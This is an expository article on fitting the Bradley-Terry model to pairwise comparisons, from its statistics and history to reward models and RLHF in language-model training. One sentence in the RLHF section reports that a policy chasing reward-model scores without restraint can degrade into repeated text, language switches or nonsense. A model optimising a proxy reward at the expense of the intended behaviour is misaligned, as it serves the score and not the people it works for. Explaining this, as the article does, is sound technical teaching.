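# Maximum likelihood estimation on pairwise preference data, from the Bradley-Terry model to language model training

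## The model, the likelihood and a small example

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two items is better than the other. It gives each item a number and makes the probability that one item beats another depend on the difference between their numbers. Maximum likelihood estimation is the usual way to estimate those numbers from recorded wins and losses. The model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess players in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses in wine tasting, journal citations, animal behaviour, font selection and educational assessment. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use it. People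 compare two answers to the same question, and the developers fit the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons to get a training signal for the language model.

### Comparing instead of rating

Picking the better of two items needs no scale, whereas scoring each item from 1 to 5 depends on people using the scale consistently. Scores look simpler to collect and carry more information than a bare win, but two people may give different scores to items they judge equally good. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even after careful training, the scale can vary substantially between participants, or within one participant who repeats the experiment on another day. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes the same point about judging conversations with a chatbot, because a judge who rates conversations must apply one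 standard to all of them, while a judge who compares two has to consider only those two.

Experiments in several fields support this. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested both methods on paintings, with five expert raters. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (a coefficient that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orderings), was higher for comparisons in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The advantage was largest for the overall impression and smallest for colouring, which fits the idea that comparison helps most where the criterion is vague. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) used a fairer test, converting each rater's scores for image captions into the comparisons they implied, without ties, before measuring agreement. Direct comparisons were still more consistent, and they were faster to collect,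 though the time saved can be modest. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, participants finished a page of comparisons about 6 seconds sooner than a page of ratings (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.8 seconds). The same study found a rank correlation of only about 0.45 between the two methods' results, so either the methods measure somewhat different things or at least one of them is noisy.

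Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the argument into machine learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used human judgements of short video clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They chose comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether a network learns better from comparisons than from scores, replacing the human judge with a program that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on how easily people can give them consistently than on a general advantage for the learning algorithm.

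A ranking does not record how large a difference was, as *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) points out. The paper also collected both ratings and rankings of language model responses and found pairs on which the two contradicted each other. Some developers ask for graded comparisons, for instance on five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most common practice is to discard the grades before training and keep only the winner and the loser. Any information about the size of a difference then has to come from how often one item beats another.

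### Strengths, scores and log-odds

Give each item $i$ a positive number $\gamma_i$, its strength. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

An item of strength 4 has a four in five chance of beating an item of strength 1. An item of strength 40 has the same chance against one of strength 10, because only the ratio of the strengths matters. The basic model has no ties, so the two items' chances of winning add up to 1.

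Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward in calculation, so most modern work uses their natural logarithms. Write $u_i = \log \gamma_i$ for the score of item $i$, which can be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\gamma_i$ gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The curve flattens at both ends, so widening the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the favourite's chances, but widening it from 3 to 4 adds only about 3.

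The gap itself has a simple meaning in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) writes the relation out:

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = u_i - u_j.$$

A difference in scores is a difference in log-odds. One extra point of score multiplies the odds of winning by $e \approx 2.72$, wherever the two items started. (Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero.)

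The gap between two items' scores measures how reliably people prefer one to the other, which may or may not correspond to how strongly they prefer it. If every judge finds A very slightly better than B, A wins every comparison, and the gap is as large as if every judge had found A vastly better.

### Likelihood and the maximum likelihood estimate

For any given set of scores, the model assigns a probability to every possible list of results. The likelihood is that probability for the results that people actually recorded, treated as a function of the scores. If the comparisons are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$,

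$$L(u) = \prod_{i \neq j} \sigma(u_i - u_j)^{w_{ij}}, \qquad \ell(u) = \log L(u) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j).$$

The second expression is the log-likelihood. Statisticians prefer it because sums are easier to handle than products of many small numbers, and because both expressions peak at the same scores, since the logarithm increases with its argument. Those scores are the maximum likelihood estimate, the scores under which the recorded results were most probable. This doesn't mean they are the most probable scores, because the likelihood alone doesn't assign probabilities to scores.

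A small example shows the whole procedure. Judges compare three items, A, B and C, and see each pair 15 times. A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5, and A beats C 12–3. Here are three candidate sets of strengths with the win rates they imply:

| Strengths A : B : C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −31.19 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −26.60 |
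| 9 : 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −27.79 |
| Observed rates | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | |

With equal strengths every comparison is a coin toss, and the log-likelihood is $45 \log \tfrac12 \approx -31.19$. With strengths 4 : 2 : 1 it is

$$2\left(10 \log \tfrac23 + 5 \log \tfrac13\right) + 12 \log \tfrac45 + 3 \log \tfrac15 \approx -26.60.$$

The log-likelihoods differ by 4.59, so the recorded results are almost a hundred times ($e^{4.59}$) as probable under 4 : 2 : 1 as under equal strengths. Strengths of 9 : 3 : 1 put the items in the right order but have a lower likelihood than 4 : 2 : 1, because they make upsets such as C's three wins over A too improbable.

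No other strengths give these data a higher likelihood than 4 : 2 : 1. A pair with $k$ wins in $n$ comparisons contributes $k \log p + (n-k) \log(1-p)$ to the log-likelihood, which is largest when $p$ equals the observed rate $k/n$. Strengths of 4 : 2 : 1 match the observed rates for all three pairs, so they maximize all three contributions at once. With C's score set to zero, the estimated scores are $u_A = \log 4 \approx 1.386$ and $u_B = \log 2 \approx 0.693$.

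The model fits this example perfectly because of the numbers chosen. Two score gaps determine all three win rates, so a perfect fit requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Here both of those odds are 2 to 1, so A must beat C at 4 to 1, which matches the 12–3 record. If A had beaten C only 10–5, no strengths could have produced all three observed rates. The maximum likelihood estimate would then be a compromise, giving 61.5% for A over B and for B over C, and 71.8% for A over C, compared with an observed 66.7% for every pair. Real data nearly always require such a compromise, and finding it takes a numerical search.

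Fitting the scores is an instance of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the construction. Each comparison becomes one row of data, with an input of +1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. A comparison of A with B is the row (1, −1, 0), and its outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products and passes the sum through $\sigma$. For this row the sum is $u_A - u_B$, so the coefficients are the scores. Given the 45 rows of the example, with no constant term and C's score held at zero, ordinary statistical software returns 1.386 and 0.693.

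### From three items to two responses

In language model training the two items are responses to one prompt, the text to which the model has to reply. Call the prompt $x$, the chosen response (the winner) $y_c$ and the rejected response (the loser) $y_r$. A separate score for each response would be useless here. The responses are freshly generated texts, most of which turn up in one comparison or a handful, and nobody needs a score for a text that will never appear again. So the table of scores gives way to a function $r(x, y)$, the reward model: a neural network, usually itself a language model with its output layer changed, that reads a prompt and a response and produces one number. The formula stays as it was:

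$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Only the network's parameters are left to estimate, and all the comparisons share them. Fang and colleagues note that this sharing makes it possible to predict preferences between responses that no one has compared.

Machine learning usually minimizes the negative log-likelihood as a loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood. The loss on one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$. It is 0.69 when the network scores the two responses equally, 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. However good the network is, its average loss on new comparisons will not normally fall to zero, because judges disagree. In the three-item example, the judges' verdicts on each pair were mixed, and even the best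 possible scores give an average loss of $26.60 / 45 \approx 0.59$ per comparison, compared with 0.69 for predicting each outcome with probability 1/2.

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train a policy, which is the language model itself regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training starts from a copy of an earlier model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable; then the cycle repeats with new prompts. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up producing repeated text, sudden switches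 of language or plain nonsense, to take some of the failures that Lambert describes. The objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, whose weight $\beta$ the developers set. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which limits how much it can change to increase reward. According to Lambert, most implementations of RLHF still used such a penalty in 2026.

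KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. In the training objective, $P$ is the policy, so the penalty is largest where the policy often gives responses that the reference policy would almost never give. The sum runs over every possible text, which is too many to enumerate, so programs sample responses from the policy and average $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the sample.

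In an example with only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each response half the time and the trained policy gives the better one 80% of the time. The divergence is $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4 \approx 0.19$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.019 units of reward. The shift raises the expected reward by 0.3 times the gap between the two responses' scores, so it increases the objective if that gap exceeds about 0.064. At $\beta = 1$ the gap would have to exceed about 0.64.

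## How the model arose and what it assumes, 1927 to 1975

The formula that developers now use in reward models was in print by 1929. Psychologists, chess enthusiasts and food scientists arrived at it or a very similar one, mostly without knowing of one another's work. The arguments for it came later and rest on different assumptions.

### Noisy sensations and unfinished tournaments

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two specimens repeatedly do not always give the same answer. He supposed that each specimen produces a sensation that varies around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever specimen produces the stronger sensation at that moment. The closer the two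 typical values are, the more often the judge's preference will reverse, so the proportion of judgements in favour of one specimen indicates how far apart the values are.

Thurstone gave the sensations a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two such sensations is then also normal, which leads to his law:

$$u_1 - u_2 = z_{12}\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}.$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the typical values, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the sensations, and $z_{12}$ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations (0 for 50%, 0.43 for 67%, 1.28 for 90%). The correlation $r$ allows for a judge in a generous mood, who overrates both specimens, and for contrast effects, which push the two sensations apart. If every pair has its own $r$, each new pair adds an unknown along with its equation, so the values cannot be determined. Thurstone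 therefore worked through five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, $r$ is zero and all the standard deviations equal 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{2}\, z_{12}$. He thought this suitable only for "rather coarse scaling". Statisticians call Case V the Thurstone–Mosteller model because Frederick Mosteller developed its statistical treatment in 1951.

For a single judge, Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the scale's definition, since he spaced the scale so that the judge's sensations were normally distributed. For a group of judges, he accepted that normality was an assumption, but thought it safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about some feature of the specimen.

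Ernst Zermelo, best known for his work on set theory, wanted to rank chess players. In *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, the 2001 English version of his paper, he accepted that counting wins works well when all players meet equally often. He wrote that it fails when a tournament breaks off early. Suppose A beats B 10–5 and B beats C 27–3, but the tournament ends before A and C play. B has won 32 of 45 games (71%) and A has won 10 of 15 (67%), so B leads on both wins and win rate despite losing to A two times in three. Zermelo instead fitted what statisticians now call the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. The estimated strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 18:9:1, which puts A first and implies that A would beat C in 18 games out of 19.

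Glickman observes in *Introductory note to 1928* (2013) that Zermelo simply asserted the formula. (Glickman dates Zermelo's paper to 1928, while others cite it as 1929.) A footnote in Zermelo's paper implied that draws could be included by doubling all the wins and losses, then counting each draw as one win and one loss. This makes the estimates look more precise than they are, because it doubles the apparent amount of data. David and Edwards write in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (2001) that statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s.

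By then Bradley and Terry had rediscovered the model. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to tests of taste and smell, in which judges tire quickly and do better with few samples at a time. With only two items, each item's chance of winning can serve as its strength. Bradley and Terry extended this to more items by giving each one a strength and calculating the chances of winning from the ratios of those strengths. Bradley called this step "heuristic", so their 1952 paper did not derive the formula from deeper principles either. Hamilton and colleagues have since collected about two dozen justifications for it.

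### Odds that multiply along a chain

The statistician I. J. Good supplied one of the earliest in 1955. Write $O_{ij}$ for the odds that $i$ beats $j$. Good's rule is that odds multiply along a chain, as they did in the three-item example:

$$O_{ij} \times O_{jk} = O_{ik}.$$

We can pick any item as a reference, item 0, and write $\gamma_i = O_{i0}$ for the odds that item $i$ beats it. The odds that the reference beats $j$ are $O_{0j} = 1/\gamma_j$, so the rule gives $O_{ij} = O_{i0} \times O_{0j} = \gamma_i/\gamma_j$. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is therefore $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

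Thomas Jech gave an argument for the rule in 1983, which Hamilton and colleagues report. Suppose $i$ and $k$ never meet, but both play $j$. Jech counts a win for $i$ over $k$ when $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, counts a loss when both results are reversed, and ignores the mixed cases. The odds in favour of $i$ are then exactly the product of the two observed odds. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues think "a little bold". Thurstone's Case V is also a reasonable model, and it breaks the rule slightly.

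### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce considered choices from menus of any size. Let $T$ be the full set of options, $S$ a smaller menu drawn from it, and $P_S(i)$ the probability that a person offered $S$ chooses $i$. His choice axiom, published in 1959, is

$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}.$$

When some options disappear, the probabilities of the remaining ones grow by the same factor. If A, B and C have strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, a person offered all three chooses them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Without C, the probabilities of A and B become 4/6 and 2/6. The model follows from setting $\gamma_i = P_T(i)$ and letting $S$ contain only $i$ and $j$.

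A was twice as likely as B in both cases. Under Luce's axiom, the ratio between two options' probabilities never depends on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Good's rule concerns only pairs, so the axiom is a stronger assumption than the Bradley-Terry model requires.

### Random utilities with Gumbel errors

The model also follows from Thurstone's picture with a different error distribution. Let the sensation, or utility, of item $i$ be $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With $\gamma_i = e^{u_i}$, the probability that item $i$'s utility is at most $x$ is

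$$F_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x - u_i)}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\gamma_i e^{-x}\right).$$

Item $i$ wins if its utility takes some value $x$ and item $j$'s utility falls below $x$. Adding up over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F_j(x)\, F_i'(x)\, dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \gamma_i e^{-x} \exp\!\left(-(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)e^{-x}\right) dx.$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns this into a standard integral:

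$$\int_0^\infty \gamma_i e^{-(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)t}\, dt = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = \sigma(u_i - u_j).$$

Item $i$ wins when $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i$ is less than $u_i - u_j$. Because the calculation holds for every value of $u_i - u_j$, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has the logistic function $\sigma$ as its cumulative distribution function.

W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh pointed out in 1967 that the Gumbel distribution often results if a sensation is the largest of many stimuli. If a sensation is instead the average of many small stimuli, it tends towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. Pairwise comparisons cannot confirm the Gumbel explanation. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other error distributions give exactly the same probabilities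 for pairs. Luce's axiom singles out the Gumbel distribution only when people also choose among three items.

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden built models of this kind for choices such as how to travel to work. He modeled each option's utility as a score $u_i$, computed from measurable attributes such as cost and journey time, plus a Gumbel error. The probability of choosing $i$ from menu $S$ is then $e^{u_i} / \sum_{k \in S} e^{u_k}$. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats as equivalent to Luce's rule. Because the scores were computed from attributes, the model could also predict demand for an option that nobody had yet been offered, much as a reward model can score new responses.

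### Why win totals are enough

Write $w_i$ for the total number of wins of item $i$ and $n_{ij}$ for the number of times judges compared $i$ with $j$. The log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model rearranges to

$$\ell(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \log\left(e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}\right).$$

Given the schedule of comparisons, the estimates depend only on how many times each item won, not on which opponents it beat. Statisticians call such a summary of the results a sufficient statistic.

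In the earlier three-item example, A, B and C had totals of 22, 15 and 8 wins. The totals would have been the same if A had beaten B 9–6, B had beaten C 9–6 and A had beaten C 13–2. The value of the likelihood and the estimates of 4 : 2 : 1 would therefore also be the same, although those strengths would no longer match the observed win rates.

Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved the converse in 1963, that if win totals are sufficient, the model must be Bradley-Terry. The proof, as Hamilton and colleagues present it, considers a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged. If totals are sufficient, the likelihood must also be unchanged, so the cycle must be equally probable in both directions. That condition is equivalent to Good's rule, from which the model follows.

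Whether this property is desirable depends on the use. Hamilton and colleagues give an example of five teams that each play one another once. Team E beats only A, one of the joint leaders, and team D beats only E. D and E have one win each, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strength. Undamped PageRank, a relative of the method behind Google's original search engine, places E joint first because its one win was against A.

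Win totals also lead to the model by way of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when every outcome is a coin toss. Suppose that the only requirement on the win probabilities $p_{ij}$ is that each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Many tables of probabilities meet it. Maximizing the total entropy with a Lagrange multiplier $\eta_i$ for each item's requirement gives

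$$\log\frac{1 - p_{ij}}{p_{ij}} = \eta_i - \eta_j$$

for every pair that judges compared. With $u_i = -\eta_i$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. R. J. Henery and Harry Joe published the result in the 1980s, though Glickman suspects that Zermelo's familiarity with statistical mechanics, where such arguments are common, may have guided his choice sixty years earlier. The result makes the model a sensible default for someone who knows only the totals. It is no evidence that people judge this way, and Luce himself doubted that maximum entropy applied to human choice.

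### The normal and logistic curves compared

The choice between Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's comes down to the shape of one curve. The two models use different units, so a fair comparison first rescales one of them. Dividing the logistic score gap by 1.702 before applying the normal curve brings the two curves about as close together as they can get:

| Score gap | Logistic win rate | Normal win rate, rescaled |
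|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% |

The logistic and normal curves are never more than one percentage point apart. Data on one pair cannot distinguish the models, because either can fit any win rate with a suitable gap. They differ only in the win rates they imply when gaps are added. If A beats B and B beats C two times in three, the logistic model implies that A beats C 80.0% of the time, and the normal model implies 80.6%. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, it would take about 21,000 comparisons of A with C to make that difference twice the standard error. Bradley cites an experiment on typewriter carbon papers as a practical comparison and says the two models give very similar results in applications. He preferred the logistic version because it had more extensions.

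The curves do differ for extreme mismatches. At a gap of 6, the weaker item wins about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic model and once in 4,700 under the normal one. A single upset, perhaps from a judge who pressed the wrong button, can therefore shift the normal model's estimates much more than the logistic model's.

### Rankings and ties

In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett published a model for complete rankings that uses Luce's rule repeatedly. The judge picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For items numbered in the order of the ranking, from first to last,

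$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_j + \gamma_{j+1} + \dots + \gamma_k}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model. If A, B and C have strengths in the ratio 4:2:1, the ranking A, B, C has probability $\tfrac47 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{8}{21} \approx 0.38$, and the reverse ranking has probability $\tfrac17 \times \tfrac26 = \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 0.05$. The three rankings that place A above B have a combined probability of 2/3, the same as the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B.

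Judges sometimes cannot choose between two items. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 adds one parameter, $\nu \ge 0$, for the tendency to tie:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}.$$

At $\nu = 1$, two equally strong items each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. With strengths of 4 and 1, the stronger item wins with probability 4/7, ties with probability 2/7 and loses with probability 1/7, so the odds among decisive results are still 4 to 1. Ties become rarer as the strengths grow further apart. Hamilton and colleagues note that this model suits sports in which a draw earns half as many points as a win, because total points then take the place of total wins.

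### What the model assumes

The model's largest assumption is that one number per item is enough. Ten items form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the Bradley-Terry model derives all 45 probabilities from only nine free score gaps. Data can contradict this assumption, and Bradley tested it on 372 judgements of four variants of a food product. The fitted strengths implied that the first variant would beat the second about 24 times in 140, and it had done so 28 times. Over all the pairs, the discrepancies gave a test statistic of 2.02, well below 5.99, the conventional threshold for rejecting the model. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well. When it failed, it was often because one product had a characteristic that the others lacked.

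The model also assumes that each item has the same rating for every judge. In Bradley and Terry's paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, the other in 7 of 10. Pooling their judgements gives the diets 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, which looks like near-indifference even though the judges had clear and conflicting preferences.

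The likelihood also treats the judgements as independent. This assumption fails when a judge remembers earlier answers or an analyst splits a ranking into pairs. A ranking of three items yields three results that can never form a cycle, whereas three independent judgements can. For the ranking A, B, C above, multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.36, not the Plackett-Luce value of 0.38. Fang and colleagues add that statistical analyses usually assume the choice of items to compare does not depend on the items' strengths.

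Both the normal and the logistic model imply strong stochastic transitivity. If $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then $i$ must beat $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 70% and 60%, $i$ must beat $k$ at least 70% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 77.8%. Cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, violate this condition, but a sensible person's choices can violate it too. Someone undecided between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome would almost always prefer Paris plus ten euros to Paris alone. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to prefer Paris plus ten euros to Rome almost every time, even though ten euros would barely affect their choice between the cities. The two Paris offers differ only in the money, so a mood that favours one favours both. Thurstone's general law could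 represent this with a high correlation between those two offers, but he gave up correlations that vary by pair to make the problem solvable.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has the same difficulty when there are more than two options. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The commuter is indifferent between the buses, so any two of the three options split 50–50. Luce's axiom then gives each option a probability of 1/3, so adding a bus of a different colour lowers the chance of driving from 1/2 to 1/3. A more plausible result is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, but that would make the car twice as likely as the red bus. They were equally likely before, and under the axiom that ratio must stay the same.

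The Bradley-Terry model fits all three pairs in this example perfectly by assigning the options equal strengths. The mistake appears only when someone uses those strengths to predict a choice among all three options. The model treats the random errors in the two buses' utilities as independent, although whatever puts the commuter off one bus on a given morning will also put them off the other.

Duplicates cause no problem if every option has the same number of them. In the bus example, only one of the two original options gained a copy. Yellott imagined offering a person coffee, tea or milk, and then several identical cups of each, in equal numbers. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. He proved that, among models with independent and identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel version guarantees this.

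The usual defence of the axiom is practical. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that critics find it too restrictive, but note that people often use it anyway because it keeps the mathematics tractable. Ten items form 1,013 possible menus of two or more, and under the axiom the choice probabilities for all of them can be calculated from ten strengths by simple division. Correlated normal errors could account for the bus example, but they require estimating up to 45 correlations, and the choice probabilities for large menus become integrals with no simple formula. The practical defence does not answer the counterexample. The axiom introduces little error when the options are about equally distinct, and much more when some are near-copies of others, as responses sampled from a single language model can be.

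## When the estimate exists, how it is computed and how accurate it is

In the three-item example, every item had won some comparisons against each of the others, and the likelihood peaked at strengths of 4 : 2 : 1. Some records of wins and losses have no peak. Suppose that A had beaten both B and C 15–0, while B still beat C 10–5. Holding B and C at 2 : 1 and raising only A's strength gives these values:

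| Strength of A | Score of A | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | −18.98 |
| 40 | 3.69 | −10.65 |
| 400 | 5.99 | −9.66 |
| 4,000 | 8.29 | −9.56 |

Because A never lost, a higher score for A makes each of its results more probable. The log-likelihood can get arbitrarily close to −9.55 but never reach that value, so no finite scores maximize it. Statisticians usually say the estimate of A's score is infinite.

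### Ford's condition

A finite estimate exists if and only if, however we split the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. L. R. Ford Jr. published this condition in 1957, and Zermelo had already derived a similar result.

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes the two ways a record can break this rule. If the items split into two groups that were never compared with each other, the data don't determine the scores of one group relative to the other. If one group won every comparison with the other, doubling all its members' strengths always raises the likelihood. Probabilities within each group depend only on ratios of strengths, so they stay the same, while every observed result between the groups becomes more probable.

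The second problem can arise even when no item is unbeaten. For example, two experts may each win some games against the other, and two beginners may do the same. If the experts win every game against the beginners, all four players have both wins and losses, but the estimated gap between the two pairs is still infinite.

Ford's condition is also sufficient. If the scores move steadily from any starting point in a fixed direction that raises some relative to others, the items can be split into the fastest risers and the rest. Under Ford's condition, some item in the slower group has beaten one of the fastest risers. The model's probability for that result falls towards zero as the gap between the two items widens, so the log-likelihood falls without limit. This happens in every such direction, so the log-likelihood peaks at finite scores. The peak is unique once one score is held fixed, because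 the log-likelihood then curves downwards everywhere.

One can check the condition by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It holds if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. With three items, for example, it holds if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A connected comparison graph does not ensure this, because the directions of the arrows depend on the results, so no schedule of comparisons can guarantee a finite estimate in advance.

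Analysts often deal with violations by deleting items. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, dropped three of 66 wild vervet monkeys from a record of their dominance contests for this reason. Deletion is awkward when the aim is to find the best item, since an unbeaten item is a natural candidate. (Reward models avoid the problem of disconnected items because all responses share the network's parameters, but infinite gaps return in direct preference optimization.)

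### Penalties and priors

A ridge penalty keeps the estimate finite by charging for large scores. Instead of $\ell(u)$, the analyst maximizes

$$\ell(u) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i u_i^2,$$

where the analyst chooses the weight $\lambda > 0$. The charge eventually outweighs any gain in likelihood, so a finite maximum exists whatever the results. How large the scores become depends on $\lambda$. If A beats B 10–0, a weight of 1 gives a score gap of 2.13, or an 89% chance that A wins the next comparison. A weight of 0.1 gives a gap of 3.91 and a chance of 98%. The ten results show only that A's chance is high, and the penalty largely determines how high.

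The Bayesian version of this remedy is a prior, a probability distribution over the scores representing what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. Maximizing the likelihood times the prior gives the maximum a posteriori estimate. With a normal prior of mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, this is the ridge estimate. Plain maximum likelihood corresponds to a flat prior over all real numbers, which, as Newman points out, puts nearly all its weight on arbitrarily large scores.

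Newman suggests a prior under which an item's chance of beating an average item, of strength 1, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The corresponding density for the item's score is

$$\frac{\gamma_i}{(1+\gamma_i)^2} = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + 1} \times \frac{1}{\gamma_i + 1}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability of one win and one loss against the average item, so using this prior is the same as adding those two fictitious comparisons to each item's record. They connect every item to the average one in both directions, so Ford's condition always holds. A 10–0 record now implies a 94% chance of winning. The prior also changes estimates that were already finite. For example, it shrinks the gap for an 8–2 record from 1.39 to 1.21.

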